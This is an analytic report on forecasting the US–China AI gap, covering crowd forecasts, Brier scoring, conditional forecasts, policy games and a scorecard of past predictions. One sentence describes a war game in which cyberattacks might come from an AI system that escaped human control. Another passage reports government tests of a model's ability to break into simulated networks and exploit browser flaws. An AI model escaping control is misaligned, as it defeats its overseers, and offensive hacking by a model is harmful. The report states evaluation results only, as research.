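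4. The team extended the past trend with a standard formula and subtracted this projection from the crowd's forecast. It divided the difference, called the trend departure, by the size of the projection's 95 percent confidence interval, because a small surprise in a steady series matters as much as a large one in an erratic series.
5. It averaged the trend departures for each predictor.

For 2021 the crowd expected US–China trade of $505 billion, which was $142 billion below the projection. Dividing that gap by the confidence interval of $156 billion gives a trend departure of 0.9. The other three metrics for tensions scored 1.1, 0.5 and 0, so the average of all four was 0.6. If trade had counted for half the weight and airspace for a tenth, the average would have been 0.8.

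The crowd also expected defence spending on AI to grow faster than its trend. Both results made the Virtually Integrated scenario look less likely. The forecasts supported the other two scenarios almost equally, but slightly favoured Tense Economic-Security Balance because the crowd expected commercial AI investment to grow faster too. Page and colleagues did not combine the predictors into one number per scenario, since a second round of averaging would have magnified any mistakes in choosing and weighting them.

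By 2025 tensions had risen and the AI industry was booming, so the crowd had the direction right. But the trade forecast behind that result was badly wrong. US goods trade with China was about $657 billion in 2021, according to the Census Bureau, close to the simple projection of $647 billion. Replacing the crowd's trade figure with the actual one lowers the tensions score from 0.6 to 0.4. Trade and tensions rose together, so trade is also a poor measure of tensions.

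CSET found that the crowd beat the projections overall on the first 16 questions of this kind to be settled. It warned that some questions had stayed open during the period they asked about, so some forecasters may already have seen part of the data. In a later trial about the Pentagon's relationship with Silicon Valley, CSET interviewed people on both sides before choosing the components, which reduces the risk that researchers pick metrics that suit their own view. It then collected forecasts from those people as well as from the crowd.

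### The Brier score

In January 2022, Foretell became part of INFER, a larger programme that the University of Maryland and the software company Cultivate Labs ran to support US government decisions. INFER later became the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has since closed, though its questions remain in a public archive.

The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave to "yes" and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

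In October 2024 the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024) asked whether a Chinese organisation's model would rank in the top three of Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, within 12 months. The final crowd forecast, from 88 people, was 30 percent. DeepSeek's R1 reached third place on 23 January 2025, so the forecast's Brier score was (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. The table adds two questions from the public forecasting site Metaculus.

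| Question | Forecasters | Crowd forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese model in Chatbot Arena's top three within 12 months of October 2024 | 88 | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| A frontier Chinese AI model before 2027 | 37 | 81% | Yes | 0.04 |
| A Chinese frontier model trained on US cloud compute before 2025 | 26 | 15% | No | 0.02 |

The average is 0.18, better than always answering 50 percent, but three questions are far too few to judge a crowd. The 0.49 does not prove that 30 percent was a bad forecast, because events with a 30 percent chance should happen three times in ten. Over many questions, forecasters can expect their best Brier scores by reporting the probabilities they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30 percent and reports it has an expected score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. Reporting 10 percent to sound more certain raises the expected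 score to 0.25, which is worse.

The two low scores also depend on how the platform settled the questions. Metaculus' *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?* (2024) opened on 11 January 2024 and closed with a "yes" five weeks later. But on Epoch AI's index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, so the two organisations must mean different things by "frontier". The cloud question has a different weakness. American cloud companies do not publish their customer lists, and a platform that finds no public proof of such training will answer "no" even if it took place.

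The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) worked with Metaculus on the risk of nuclear escalation between the United States and China, and found a way to partly overcome the problem of secrecy. One question is whether either country will have put a neural network into its nuclear command systems before 2028, judged by what the public knows in 2038. The ten-year wait gives secret information time to become public, but forecasters get their scores too late to learn from them.

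Questions with several possible answers are scored the same way, by adding the squared errors for all the answers. In November 2020 Foretell asked for the value of US chip exports to China in the first half of 2021. The archive of the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2020) shows that 62 people forecast the probability of five ranges. They gave the highest probability, 34 percent, to the range from $4.5 billion to $5.1 billion, and only 11 percent to the correct range, more than $5.7 billion. The crowd scored 1.02, worse than the 0.80 it would have scored by giving each range 20 percent.

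The crowd therefore underestimated both chip exports and total trade. Its members seem to have shared a belief that political tension would cut trade quickly. Averaging forecasts cancels individual mistakes but not shared ones, and adding more metrics does not help if the same belief affects every forecast.

The deadlines in forecasting questions can mislead readers too. On 9 May 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative's crowd gave a 55 percent chance that the United States would introduce new or expanded controls on AI chips, cloud access or model weights during 2025. By about 11 December the figure had fallen to 10 percent, partly because only three weeks remained. BIS restricted remote access 11 months later, so a reader who took the 10 percent as a forecast of lasting restraint would have been wrong.

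A large crowd may also know little about a technical subject. RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* therefore compares crowd forecasts with the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. Ying Yi Dang, a RAND technology fellow, helped write two lithography questions for crowd forecasters to explore which routes China might take.

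### Current forecasts of the gap

The most direct forecast of the American lead comes from Metaculus (2025). Its question, opened on 11 June 2025, asks how many months "ahead of the rest of the world" the United States will be on three measures on 1 January 2027. By October 2025, 101 people had taken part. By June 2026, the forecasts had fallen on all three measures.

| Measure | Forecast in October 2025 | Forecast in June 2026 |
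|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 2.39 months | 1.97 months |
| FrontierMath | 2.93 months | 2.31 months |
| Top capabilities benchmark | 3.05 months | 1.85 months |

These forecast gaps are much shorter than the five to seven months that best fit the evidence on general ability. The choice of tests may explain part of the difference, and "the rest of the world" includes countries other than China. Even so, the FrontierMath figure looks low, because Kimi K3 trailed a seven-month-old American model on that test in July 2026.

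Forecasters expect a longer lag in compute. Metaculus (2023) asked how many months behind a Western developer a Chinese one would be in training a model with 10^26 operations, about five times the compute of GPT-4. When forecasting closed in January 2025, the median forecast from 14 people was 11.6 months, and the middle half of the crowd's distribution ran from 6.6 to 16.1 months. That is close to the 12 months that a fivefold shortage implies if the lag depends only on training compute.

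On another Metaculus question, 27 forecasters gave a 71 percent chance in October 2024 that a Chinese frontier model would be trained mainly on Chinese AI chips before 2027. The answer may now depend on whether Meituan's LongCat-2.0, trained on Chinese chips, counts as a frontier model. In June 2026, Metaculus gave a 9 percent chance that the US and China would agree before 2029 to limit frontier AI development. The plan in *AI 2040* depends on such an agreement.

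The forecasting group Sentinel estimated when a Chinese model would reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos. The average estimate, quoted on its blog in mid-2026, was 15 December 2026, with a range from May 2026 to May 2028. scaling01's trend lines gave similar or slightly later dates. Someone replying on the blog warned that China might lack the chips to stay on trend.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments). In the survey for its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), run between 19 May and 10 June, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50 percent chance that by 2030 the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. That question is related to the US–China gap, but the main results include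 no forecast of the gap itself.

Two days after that survey closed, Washington suspended foreigners' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute did not count this as a "yes" because both models were already on sale. Many readers would call the suspension a government restriction on AI, so the result depended heavily on the question's wording.

Expert panels have also underestimated AI progress. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a set of very hard programming problems to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, though on only 15 problems. Epoch AI found an overestimate on SWE-bench Verified, where forecasters had expected 88 percent at the end of 2025 and the actual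 score was 81 percent. A panel that underestimates American and Chinese progress equally could still forecast the gap between the two countries well, so these errors are only indirect evidence of how well panels forecast the lag.

Page and colleagues thought their method needed many more metrics and forecasters to reach its potential. AI systems could supply both cheaply. In 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably caught up with superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark. One ranked above the median superforecaster on questions from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens.

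Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), written before that result, points out that many of the benchmark's questions concern weather, sport and finance, where data are plentiful, and that AI does worse on geopolitics, where data are sparse. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the comparison. But its objection applies strongly to the US–China gap, for which there are only a few years of data and no similar past episode.

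### Why a conditional forecast is not a policy's effect

A conditional forecast could supply the two probabilities that Anthropic has not published. Suppose a crowd gives a 35 percent chance of a 12-month lag at the end of 2028 if BIS strictly enforces its rule on remote access, and a 15 percent chance if it does not. The numbers in this example are invented. The 20-point difference may be mostly due to something other than enforcement, because Washington does not decide at random whether to enforce the rule.

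Suppose relations between the two countries are equally likely to be tense or calm. When they are tense, Washington is more likely to enforce the rule and to act against distillation and smuggling, and Beijing is more likely to turn away American chips, as it did with the H200. These other actions lengthen the lag whether or not BIS enforces the rule.

| Relations | Chance of strict enforcement | Chance of a 12-month lag with enforcement | Chance of a 12-month lag without enforcement |
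|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 80% | 40% | 35% |
| Calm | 20% | 15% | 10% |

Enforcement adds only 5 percentage points in both rows. In a hypothetical set of 100 futures, 50 are tense and 50 are calm, and BIS enforces the rule in 40 of the tense futures and 10 of the calm ones. A 12-month lag follows in 40 × 0.40 + 10 × 0.15 = 17.5 of these 50 futures, or 35 percent. In the 50 futures without enforcement, 10 are tense and 40 are calm, and the lag follows in 10 × 0.35 + 40 × 0.10 = 7.5, or 15 percent. The crowd's two forecasts are therefore exactly right, but a reader who takes the 20-point difference between them as the effect of the rule overstates that effect fourfold.

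The bias can also hide an effect. Suppose instead that Washington enforces hardest when Chinese models are close behind. When they are close, the 12-month lag has a 15 percent chance with enforcement and a 5 percent chance without it. When they are far behind, the chances are 45 and 35 percent. If the chance of enforcement is 80 percent when the models are close and 20 percent when they are far behind, the crowd's forecasts come to 21 percent with enforcement and 29 percent without it. Enforcement raises the chance of the lag by 10 points in both cases, but the forecasts make it appear to lower the chance by 8.

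Forecasters can reduce the problem by giving separate probabilities for each set of circumstances, as in the table, but they have to know which circumstances matter. They can also compare forecasts of the lag made just before and just after an unexpected announcement, when nearly everything else is unchanged. The announcement itself may reveal, for instance, that officials believe Chinese models are closer to US models than the public thinks, and this could also change the forecasts.

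A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition is met. In one pair of Metaculus questions, 12 people estimated when AI would be able to develop AI software. Their estimate was 13 July 2028 if the United States restricted compute before 2026, and 10 April 2027 if it did not. The United States did not restrict compute, so Metaculus annulled the first forecast, and the 15-month difference, which would interest a policymaker, can never be tested.

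### Policy games

Games address a different uncertainty, how governments and companies react to one another. In Intelligence Rising, which researchers at the University of Cambridge helped develop, teams act as the American and Chinese governments and as leading AI companies. They choose policies and research investments over several rounds, and facilitators decide the outcomes, partly by rolling dice. Players have included officials, company staff and students.

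In 2024 Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and two colleagues reviewed 43 games played over four years. Races between the teams repeatedly made the simulated world less stable. Players often negotiated international agreements, which proved hard to keep. Cybersecurity often mattered, since a research lead is worth less if a rival can steal it. Unexpected crises sometimes changed the course of a game.

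In 2025, RAND published the results of a different kind of exercise, called Robot Insurgency. Players acted as the US president's senior security advisers after a wave of cyberattacks whose source was unclear. Their preferred response depended heavily on whom they blamed. Washington might retaliate if China was responsible, but could work with Beijing to stop the attacks if an AI system had escaped human control.

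Policy games bring out options that a calculation misses. For instance, IFP's upper estimate of H200 sales did not account for Beijing's reluctance to let the chips in. A player acting as a Chinese official might well have blocked them to protect Huawei. A game about the remote-access rule could test whether cloud companies would split their clusters among data centres that each fall below the licensing threshold. Forecasters could then estimate the probability of each move the players found.

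How often an outcome occurs in a game does not show how likely it is in the real world. If, hypothetically, 30 of the 43 games had ended in a US–China agreement, the estimated underlying rate would be roughly 56 to 83 percent, but only for further games with the same rules and similar players. The games' designers decide how fast AI improves and how often an attempted theft succeeds. Players do not lose elections or revenue, and they may take risks that real leaders would avoid or make deals that real leaders could not get through Congress.

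Some evidence suggests that role-play can predict individual decisions. In 2005 the forecasting researcher Kesten Green reported tests based on eight real conflicts. Participants, mostly students, received disguised descriptions and a list of possible outcomes. Those who acted out the conflicts arrived at the real decision 62 percent of the time, about twice as often as those who only read the descriptions. Each conflict ended in one decision by a few parties with known aims, and whether Beijing admits a shipment of chips depends on a similar decision. But the size of the lag in 2028 also depends on chip yields, training methods and other engineering results, which players cannot act out.

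## How accurate were past predictions about Chinese AI?

Analysts, officials and executives have made public claims about Chinese AI for years, and enough time has passed to check some of them. The 15 claims scored here meet three conditions:

- Someone made the claim in public on a known date.
- Its wording or number is on record, in the original or in a report that repeats it.
- It concerns something that later evidence can measure, such as Huawei's chip output or the lag between Chinese and American models.

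Past predictions about Chinese AI come both from people who expected China to stay behind and from people who expected it to catch up. Claims that the gap has already closed also count as predictions, because later tests can contradict them.

The share of the 15 predictions that turned out right is a poor guide to how accurate forecasters are in general, because the list is not a random sample. Journalists quote bold claims more often than cautious ones, and four of the 15 date from July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3.

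### Who made the claims

Most of the forecasters have a stake in what they predict. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* records claims by three of them. The Chinese government set a goal for 2025 in its 2017 AI strategy. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and supports chip controls, wrote in January 2025 about how cheaper training would affect spending. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, told President Xi Jinping in February 2025 how soon China would be largely self-sufficient in chips, and he had reason to sound confident because his industry depends on state support.

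The investment firm Air Street Capital makes about ten predictions in its yearly *State of AI Report* and grades them itself a year later. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists the grades for all 69 predictions so far. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2024) doubted the popular story that China was about to overtake the United States. Stanford HAI (2026), a university institute, publishes the AI Index, a yearly statistical review.

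Two claims come from the US Commerce Department, which also writes the export controls. AI Frontiers reported the department's testimony to Congress about Huawei's output. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* summarised a finding by CAISI, the department's testing centre, that the gap between US and Chinese AI was widening.

The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* quoted the SemiAnalysis line about Chinese laboratories. After Kimi K3 came out, the news site Axios declared the American lead over in *China just erased America's AI lead*. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes a similar claim by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. OODA Loop, a website on technology and security, summarised an opinion piece that disagreed.

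Lags in the table come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) unless it names another measure.

| Who and when | Claim | Outcome by 5 December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese government, 2017 | Some Chinese AI will "achieve a world-leading level" by 2025 | Western developers adopted DeepSeek's methods | Right, but easy to meet |
| State of AI Report, 2018 | Access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers becomes part of the trade war within a year | Not by 2019; Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020 | Wrong on the date |
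| Gwern, November 2024 | The best AI data centre will not be in mainland China in 12 months, nor Chinese models clearly the best in 18 | The largest data centre and the best models were American | Right |
| Amodei, January 2025 | Cheaper training makes companies "spend more, not less" | American spending on AI rose in 2025 and 2026 | Right |
| Ren, February 2025 | China will be more than 70 percent self-sufficient across the chip supply chain by 2028 | About 30 percent of chips at the end of 2025 | Open |
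| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Chinese models will be about six months behind in mid-2026 | Seven to eight months in June, four to five in July | Right |
| US Commerce Department, mid-2025 | Huawei will make 200,000 AI chips in 2025 | About 800,000, by Epoch AI's estimate | Wrong |
| State of AI Report, October 2025 | A Chinese laboratory overtakes the American frontier on a major leaderboard within a year | Kimi K3 led only a ranking for web pages | Wrong by its own stricter test |
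| Justin Lin, then at Alibaba, January 2026 | At most a 20 percent chance that a Chinese company overtakes OpenAI and Anthropic in three to five years | None has | Open |
| Stanford HAI, April 2026 | The performance gap "has effectively closed" | CAISI measured about eight months that spring | Wrong |
| CAISI, May 2026 | The gap is widening | The lag shrank by about four months by July | Wrong |
| SemiAnalysis, July 2026 | Chinese laboratories are "too compute poor to truly reach the frontier" | Kimi K3 came close days later but did not lead | Too vague to score |
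| Axios, July 2026 | America's "commanding lead in advanced AI is gone" | Four to five months in July; an 18-point gap on the Artificial Analysis index in November | Wrong |
| Fedasiuk, July 2026 | The gap is approaching "a matter of weeks" | Five to seven weeks on the Artificial Analysis index, four to five months on the ECI | Partly right |
| Opinion piece in OODA Loop, July 2026 | Kimi K3 is good but not at the frontier, and probably lacks dangerous cyber skills | Government tests found it well behind | Right |

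Five claims were right, six were wrong and one was partly right. One is too vague to score, and two are still open. Air Street's overall record since 2018 is similar, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, though it covers many subjects besides China.

Some verdicts depend on how the prediction is worded. Air Street graded its leaderboard prediction a hit because Kimi K3 took first place in WebDev Arena. Air Street Press (2025) had stated the prediction in October 2025 as "A Chinese lab tops a global leaderboard", which K3 arguably satisfied. But before publishing the grade, the firm set a stricter test in State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*: "A narrow subtask win does not clear the bar." The table applies the stricter test, which K3 fails because building web pages is one task among many.

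The firm was also generous in grading its 2018 prediction that a laboratory in China would make "a significant research breakthrough". It counted a win in a video-recognition contest and an image model trained in four minutes as breakthroughs. The prediction would probably have come true in any year since.

### What DeepSeek's V3 and R1 proved

DeepSeek released V3, a general model, in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, on 20 January 2025. By 27 January DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in one day. Many investors concluded that American companies had bought far more chips than they needed.

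That conclusion relied on the cost of V3, which DeepSeek put at $5.576 million. The figure covered only the final training run, about 57 days on 2,048 chips, and left out salaries and the extra training that turned V3 into R1.

SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had spent $1.63 billion on servers, about 290 times the widely quoted $5.6 million. Neither figure is the cost of V3. The companies also used the servers to train other models and answer users' questions, so only part of their cost counts toward V3.

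American officials badly misjudged how Nvidia would respond to the 2022 rule, according to CSIS's government sources. The rule restricted chips that were fast both at computing and at exchanging data with other chips. Officials assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a chip that stayed under one of the two limits, and they expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017. But DeepSeek said it had used H800s, which the rule still allowed.

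The A800, the first of Nvidia's chips for China, needed no new design. Nvidia's chips contain tiny electrical fuses, which the company can blow after manufacture to switch off a defective part. To make the A800, it blew fuses on the A100 to slow the chip's connections, leaving its computing speed unchanged. The H800 took only minor re-engineering. Former officials told CSIS that the administration understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not change the rule until October 2023. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China in the year between the two rules, though some of that was for chips with little use in AI.

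The officials' assumption is not in the table because they did not publish it. It was still a damaging forecasting error, about how an American company would behave rather than about Chinese engineering.

Some commentators suspected that DeepSeek had secretly used banned H100s, which it would have had good reason to hide. The technical evidence mostly supports the company's account that it trained V3 on H800s. Industry analyst Ben Thompson pointed out that many of DeepSeek's new methods make the most of chips with slow connections, and a company with plenty of H100s would have had little reason to develop such methods. So DeepSeek probably had many H800s and could have trained V3 on them alone, though it may have had other chips too. Chinese media reported that DeepSeek trained R1 on H100s, and SemiAnalysis said it had evidence that the company had 10,000 H100s, along with 10,000 H800s and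 30,000 H20s.

Critics of the controls saw V3 and R1 as proof that the policy had failed and that developers did not need huge numbers of the best chips. Supporters replied that DeepSeek had trained on chips that a flawed rule had allowed, and that BIS had since fixed the rule. They could also cite DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had said the ban on advanced chips was his main problem. CSIS, which wants stricter enforcement, saw some merit in the claim that controls had failed but rejected the idea that chips no longer mattered.

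Both sides could claim vindication because the models were evidence about a rule that was no longer in force. Only later models could show the effect of the October 2023 rule. According to Epoch AI, at the end of 2025 no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, which suggested a lag of more than eight months. Supporters of the controls welcomed that result, but critics were pleased in July 2026 when Moonshot's Kimi K3 cut the lag to four or five months. However, Semafor's *Chinese tech grapples with compute shortage* reported that Moonshot had pieced together computing power from several cloud companies, and a model developed on rented chips is weak evidence of what a company can do with few chips.

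V3's efficiency was in line with the trend in software progress, and CSIS concludes that the surprise was that a Chinese laboratory built it. According to Epoch AI's data, training V3 took about 3.4 × 10^24 operations, against 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 21 months earlier. DeepSeek had therefore built a stronger model with about a sixth of the compute. If software progress cuts the compute needed for a given ability threefold a year, a developer at the end of 2024 should have needed about a seventh of GPT-4's compute to match it.

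Where R1 beat OpenAI's o1, its margins were also narrow. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics contest, it scored 79.8 percent to o1's 79.2, a difference of less than a fifth of one problem. In August 2026, Cloutier and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote that nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work, in contrast to Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

Amodei's forecast was more accurate than the investors'. He argued that companies would use any saving to train smarter models, because greater intelligence is so valuable. According to The Korea Times' *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* (2026), American technology companies later increased their spending on AI hardware. Amodei was partly predicting his own company's behaviour, which gave him an advantage over most forecasters.

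### When the sceptics were right

Kimi K3 set off a similar reaction on 16 July 2026. Axios wrote the next day that the model had reset the AI race overnight. Morgan Stanley called it an "all-round catch-up" in size, performance and price, according to The Korea Times. The piece that OODA Loop summarised, also from 17 July, argued that K3 was no reason to fear losing the race.

The first government test came a week after Kimi K3's release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two experiments. In the first, models had to break into a simulated company network through a chain of 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. In the second, models had to turn 41 known flaws in Google Chrome's code into working attacks. The best American models gained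 full control in 20 of the 41 on average, while K3 did not gain full control in any.

The claim that K3 was much cheaper was also only partly true. K3 cost about $0.94 a task on the Artificial Analysis tests, roughly half as much as Claude Opus 4.8 but close to GPT-5.6 Sol's $1.04. By late November the best Chinese model was 18 points behind on the Artificial Analysis index, although Tom's Hardware notes that the method had changed in the meantime.

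The sceptics' case was weaker on cyber skills. K3 completed the whole 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, so it could already take over a small, poorly defended network. A month later Zhipu's GLM-5.3 came close to Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the Chrome benchmark, so a forecaster who took the July test as reassurance about Chinese models in general would have been wrong.

### Recurring errors

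Several forecasters drew conclusions about models from facts about chips, or the reverse. SemiAnalysis was right that Chinese laboratories had much less compute than American ones, but K3 came closer to the frontier than SemiAnalysis had implied. Critics of the chip controls treated good Chinese models as proof that the controls had not worked. AI Frontiers avoided both mistakes in July 2025 by judging chips and models separately.

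Forecasts of Huawei's output were wrong by large factors, and most were too low. Even in December 2025, McGuire's median estimate for that year was half of Epoch AI's later one. Estimates for 2026 are closer together. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* gives a range of 300,000 to 600,000 Ascend 910C chips, which includes Epoch AI's estimate of 430,000.

The officials were badly wrong about the number, but Huawei was far behind Nvidia even by Epoch AI's figure.

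Forecasters also mistook single releases for trends, both when the gap seemed to widen and when it seemed to close. CAISI found a widening gap after it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, although The Decoder pointed out at the time that the Artificial Analysis index showed a roughly constant one. Two months later, CAISI's estimate of the lag for GLM-5.2 was two months shorter. Axios then took K3 as proof that the US lead had gone. Companies release strong models at irregular intervals, so the lag drops when a Chinese company publishes one and grows again until the next such release.

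Stanford HAI based its claim on several rankings, including user votes on Arena. In March 2026 the best American model there had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model 1,449. On Arena's scale, a 54-point gap means users would prefer the American model's answer about 58 percent of the time. The gap is small, but it reflects users' preferences more than the models' general ability.

Replication is easy to underrate. Cloutier and colleagues compared open and closed models in three periods and measured how long open models took to match the closed model that began each one:

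- In the period of early scaling, Meta's Llama 3.1 caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, about 17 months after its launch.
- In the reasoning period, an updated R1 caught up with o1-preview in May 2025, after 8.5 months.
- In the current period of AI agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each period, which would make the next catch-up take about two and a half months. Three periods are little evidence for this rule. If the current period began with GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their tests, the catch-up time was six months, a drop of less than a third. Llama is American, so the first figure describes open models rather than Chinese ones. A developer that catches up with the first model of a period may still be far behind the newest.

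Epoch AI describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which rivals put more effort into a method once someone has proved that it works. By the time they catch up, the leaders have usually moved on. This helps explain why forecasts of a permanent lead and forecasts of an overtaking both tend to fail.

Qian thinks Americans discussing China mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and individual examples for the whole picture. For instance, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power cannot replace missing chips. DeepSeek is famous but small, with about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025.

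Ren's forecast calls for the same caution about ambitions, since Beijing had already missed a 70 percent target for 2025. Raising the share from about 30 percent to 70 in three years would take an increase of more than 13 percentage points a year. Older, simpler chips could supply much of that gain while the memory that AI chips need stayed scarce. Ren could therefore be right about the chip industry without China being self-sufficient in AI chips.

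Many claims are too vague to be proven wrong. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could soon have 80 percent of the world's computing power, according to The Korea Times, but he didn't give a date or say how he was counting. The word "truly" makes the SemiAnalysis claim similarly hard to disprove, because a defender can always say that a Chinese model has not truly reached the frontier. A month later K3 scored above Claude Fable 5 on the firm's own mix of benchmarks, but its analysts still preferred Fable for their daily work.

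### Would a constant gap have done better?

Experts' predictions can be judged against a simple forecast that Chinese models will stay as far behind American ones as they have been on average. Epoch AI put that average lag at seven months for 2023 to 2025. For each day, it measured how long ago the best American model last scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point of each other as equal.

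The table compares the rule with four other views of the lag. The measured values, 7.6 months for GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and 4.9 months for Kimi K3 in July, are the midpoints of the ECI ranges.

| Forecast | Lag assumed (months) | Error in June (months) | Error in July (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant gap | 7 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| *AI 2027* | 6 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| AI Futures Project's range of three to six months | 4.5 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
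| CAISI's result for DeepSeek V4 Pro, carried forward | 8 | 0.4 | 3.1 |
| Stanford HAI's closed gap | 0 | 7.6 | 4.9 |

Over the two months, the constant-gap forecast and *AI 2027* each had an average error of about 1.4 months. *AI 2027* deserves some credit for giving its figure more than a year ahead. Its plot was less accurate than its numbers, since Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba still compete with one another and have not merged into one national effort.

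The rule of assuming a steady seven-month gap also does well on the 15 claims. Excluding the SemiAnalysis line, eight of them concern the gap between US and Chinese models and have a verdict. A forecaster using the rule would have accepted the three that turned out right and rejected the five that turned out wrong or only partly right. This comparison overstates the rule's accuracy, because the verdicts rely largely on the same index that supplies the seven-month figure. On the July Artificial Analysis index, K3 was only about six weeks behind.

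Fortune (2026) reported that analysts expected a Chinese model to match Fable 5 in early 2027. They may have used the rule without saying so, since Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and seven months later is January 2027.

Gwern's two tests were easy by this standard. Anyone who expected the gap to stay the same would have given the same answers, so his success is evidence against the most alarmed forecasters but not evidence of special insight into China. He acknowledged that he did not hold his view very strongly and knew no Mandarin. Unlike most others in the table, he told readers to write down what they expected in November 2024 and to ask themselves later whether events had surprised them. DeepSeek released V3 and R1 within three months, but the shock would not have changed the answers to his questions about data centres and the best model.

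Assuming a constant gap produces poor forecasts when the lag changes quickly. No Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024, when the lag stood at 14 months. A forecaster who expected the lag to stay that long would have missed the recovery that led to R1. The rule also can't predict the effect of a new policy, since it assumes that nothing important changes. Its average covers years when Chinese companies could rent American chips abroad with little restriction, and many of them will lose that access in February 2027.
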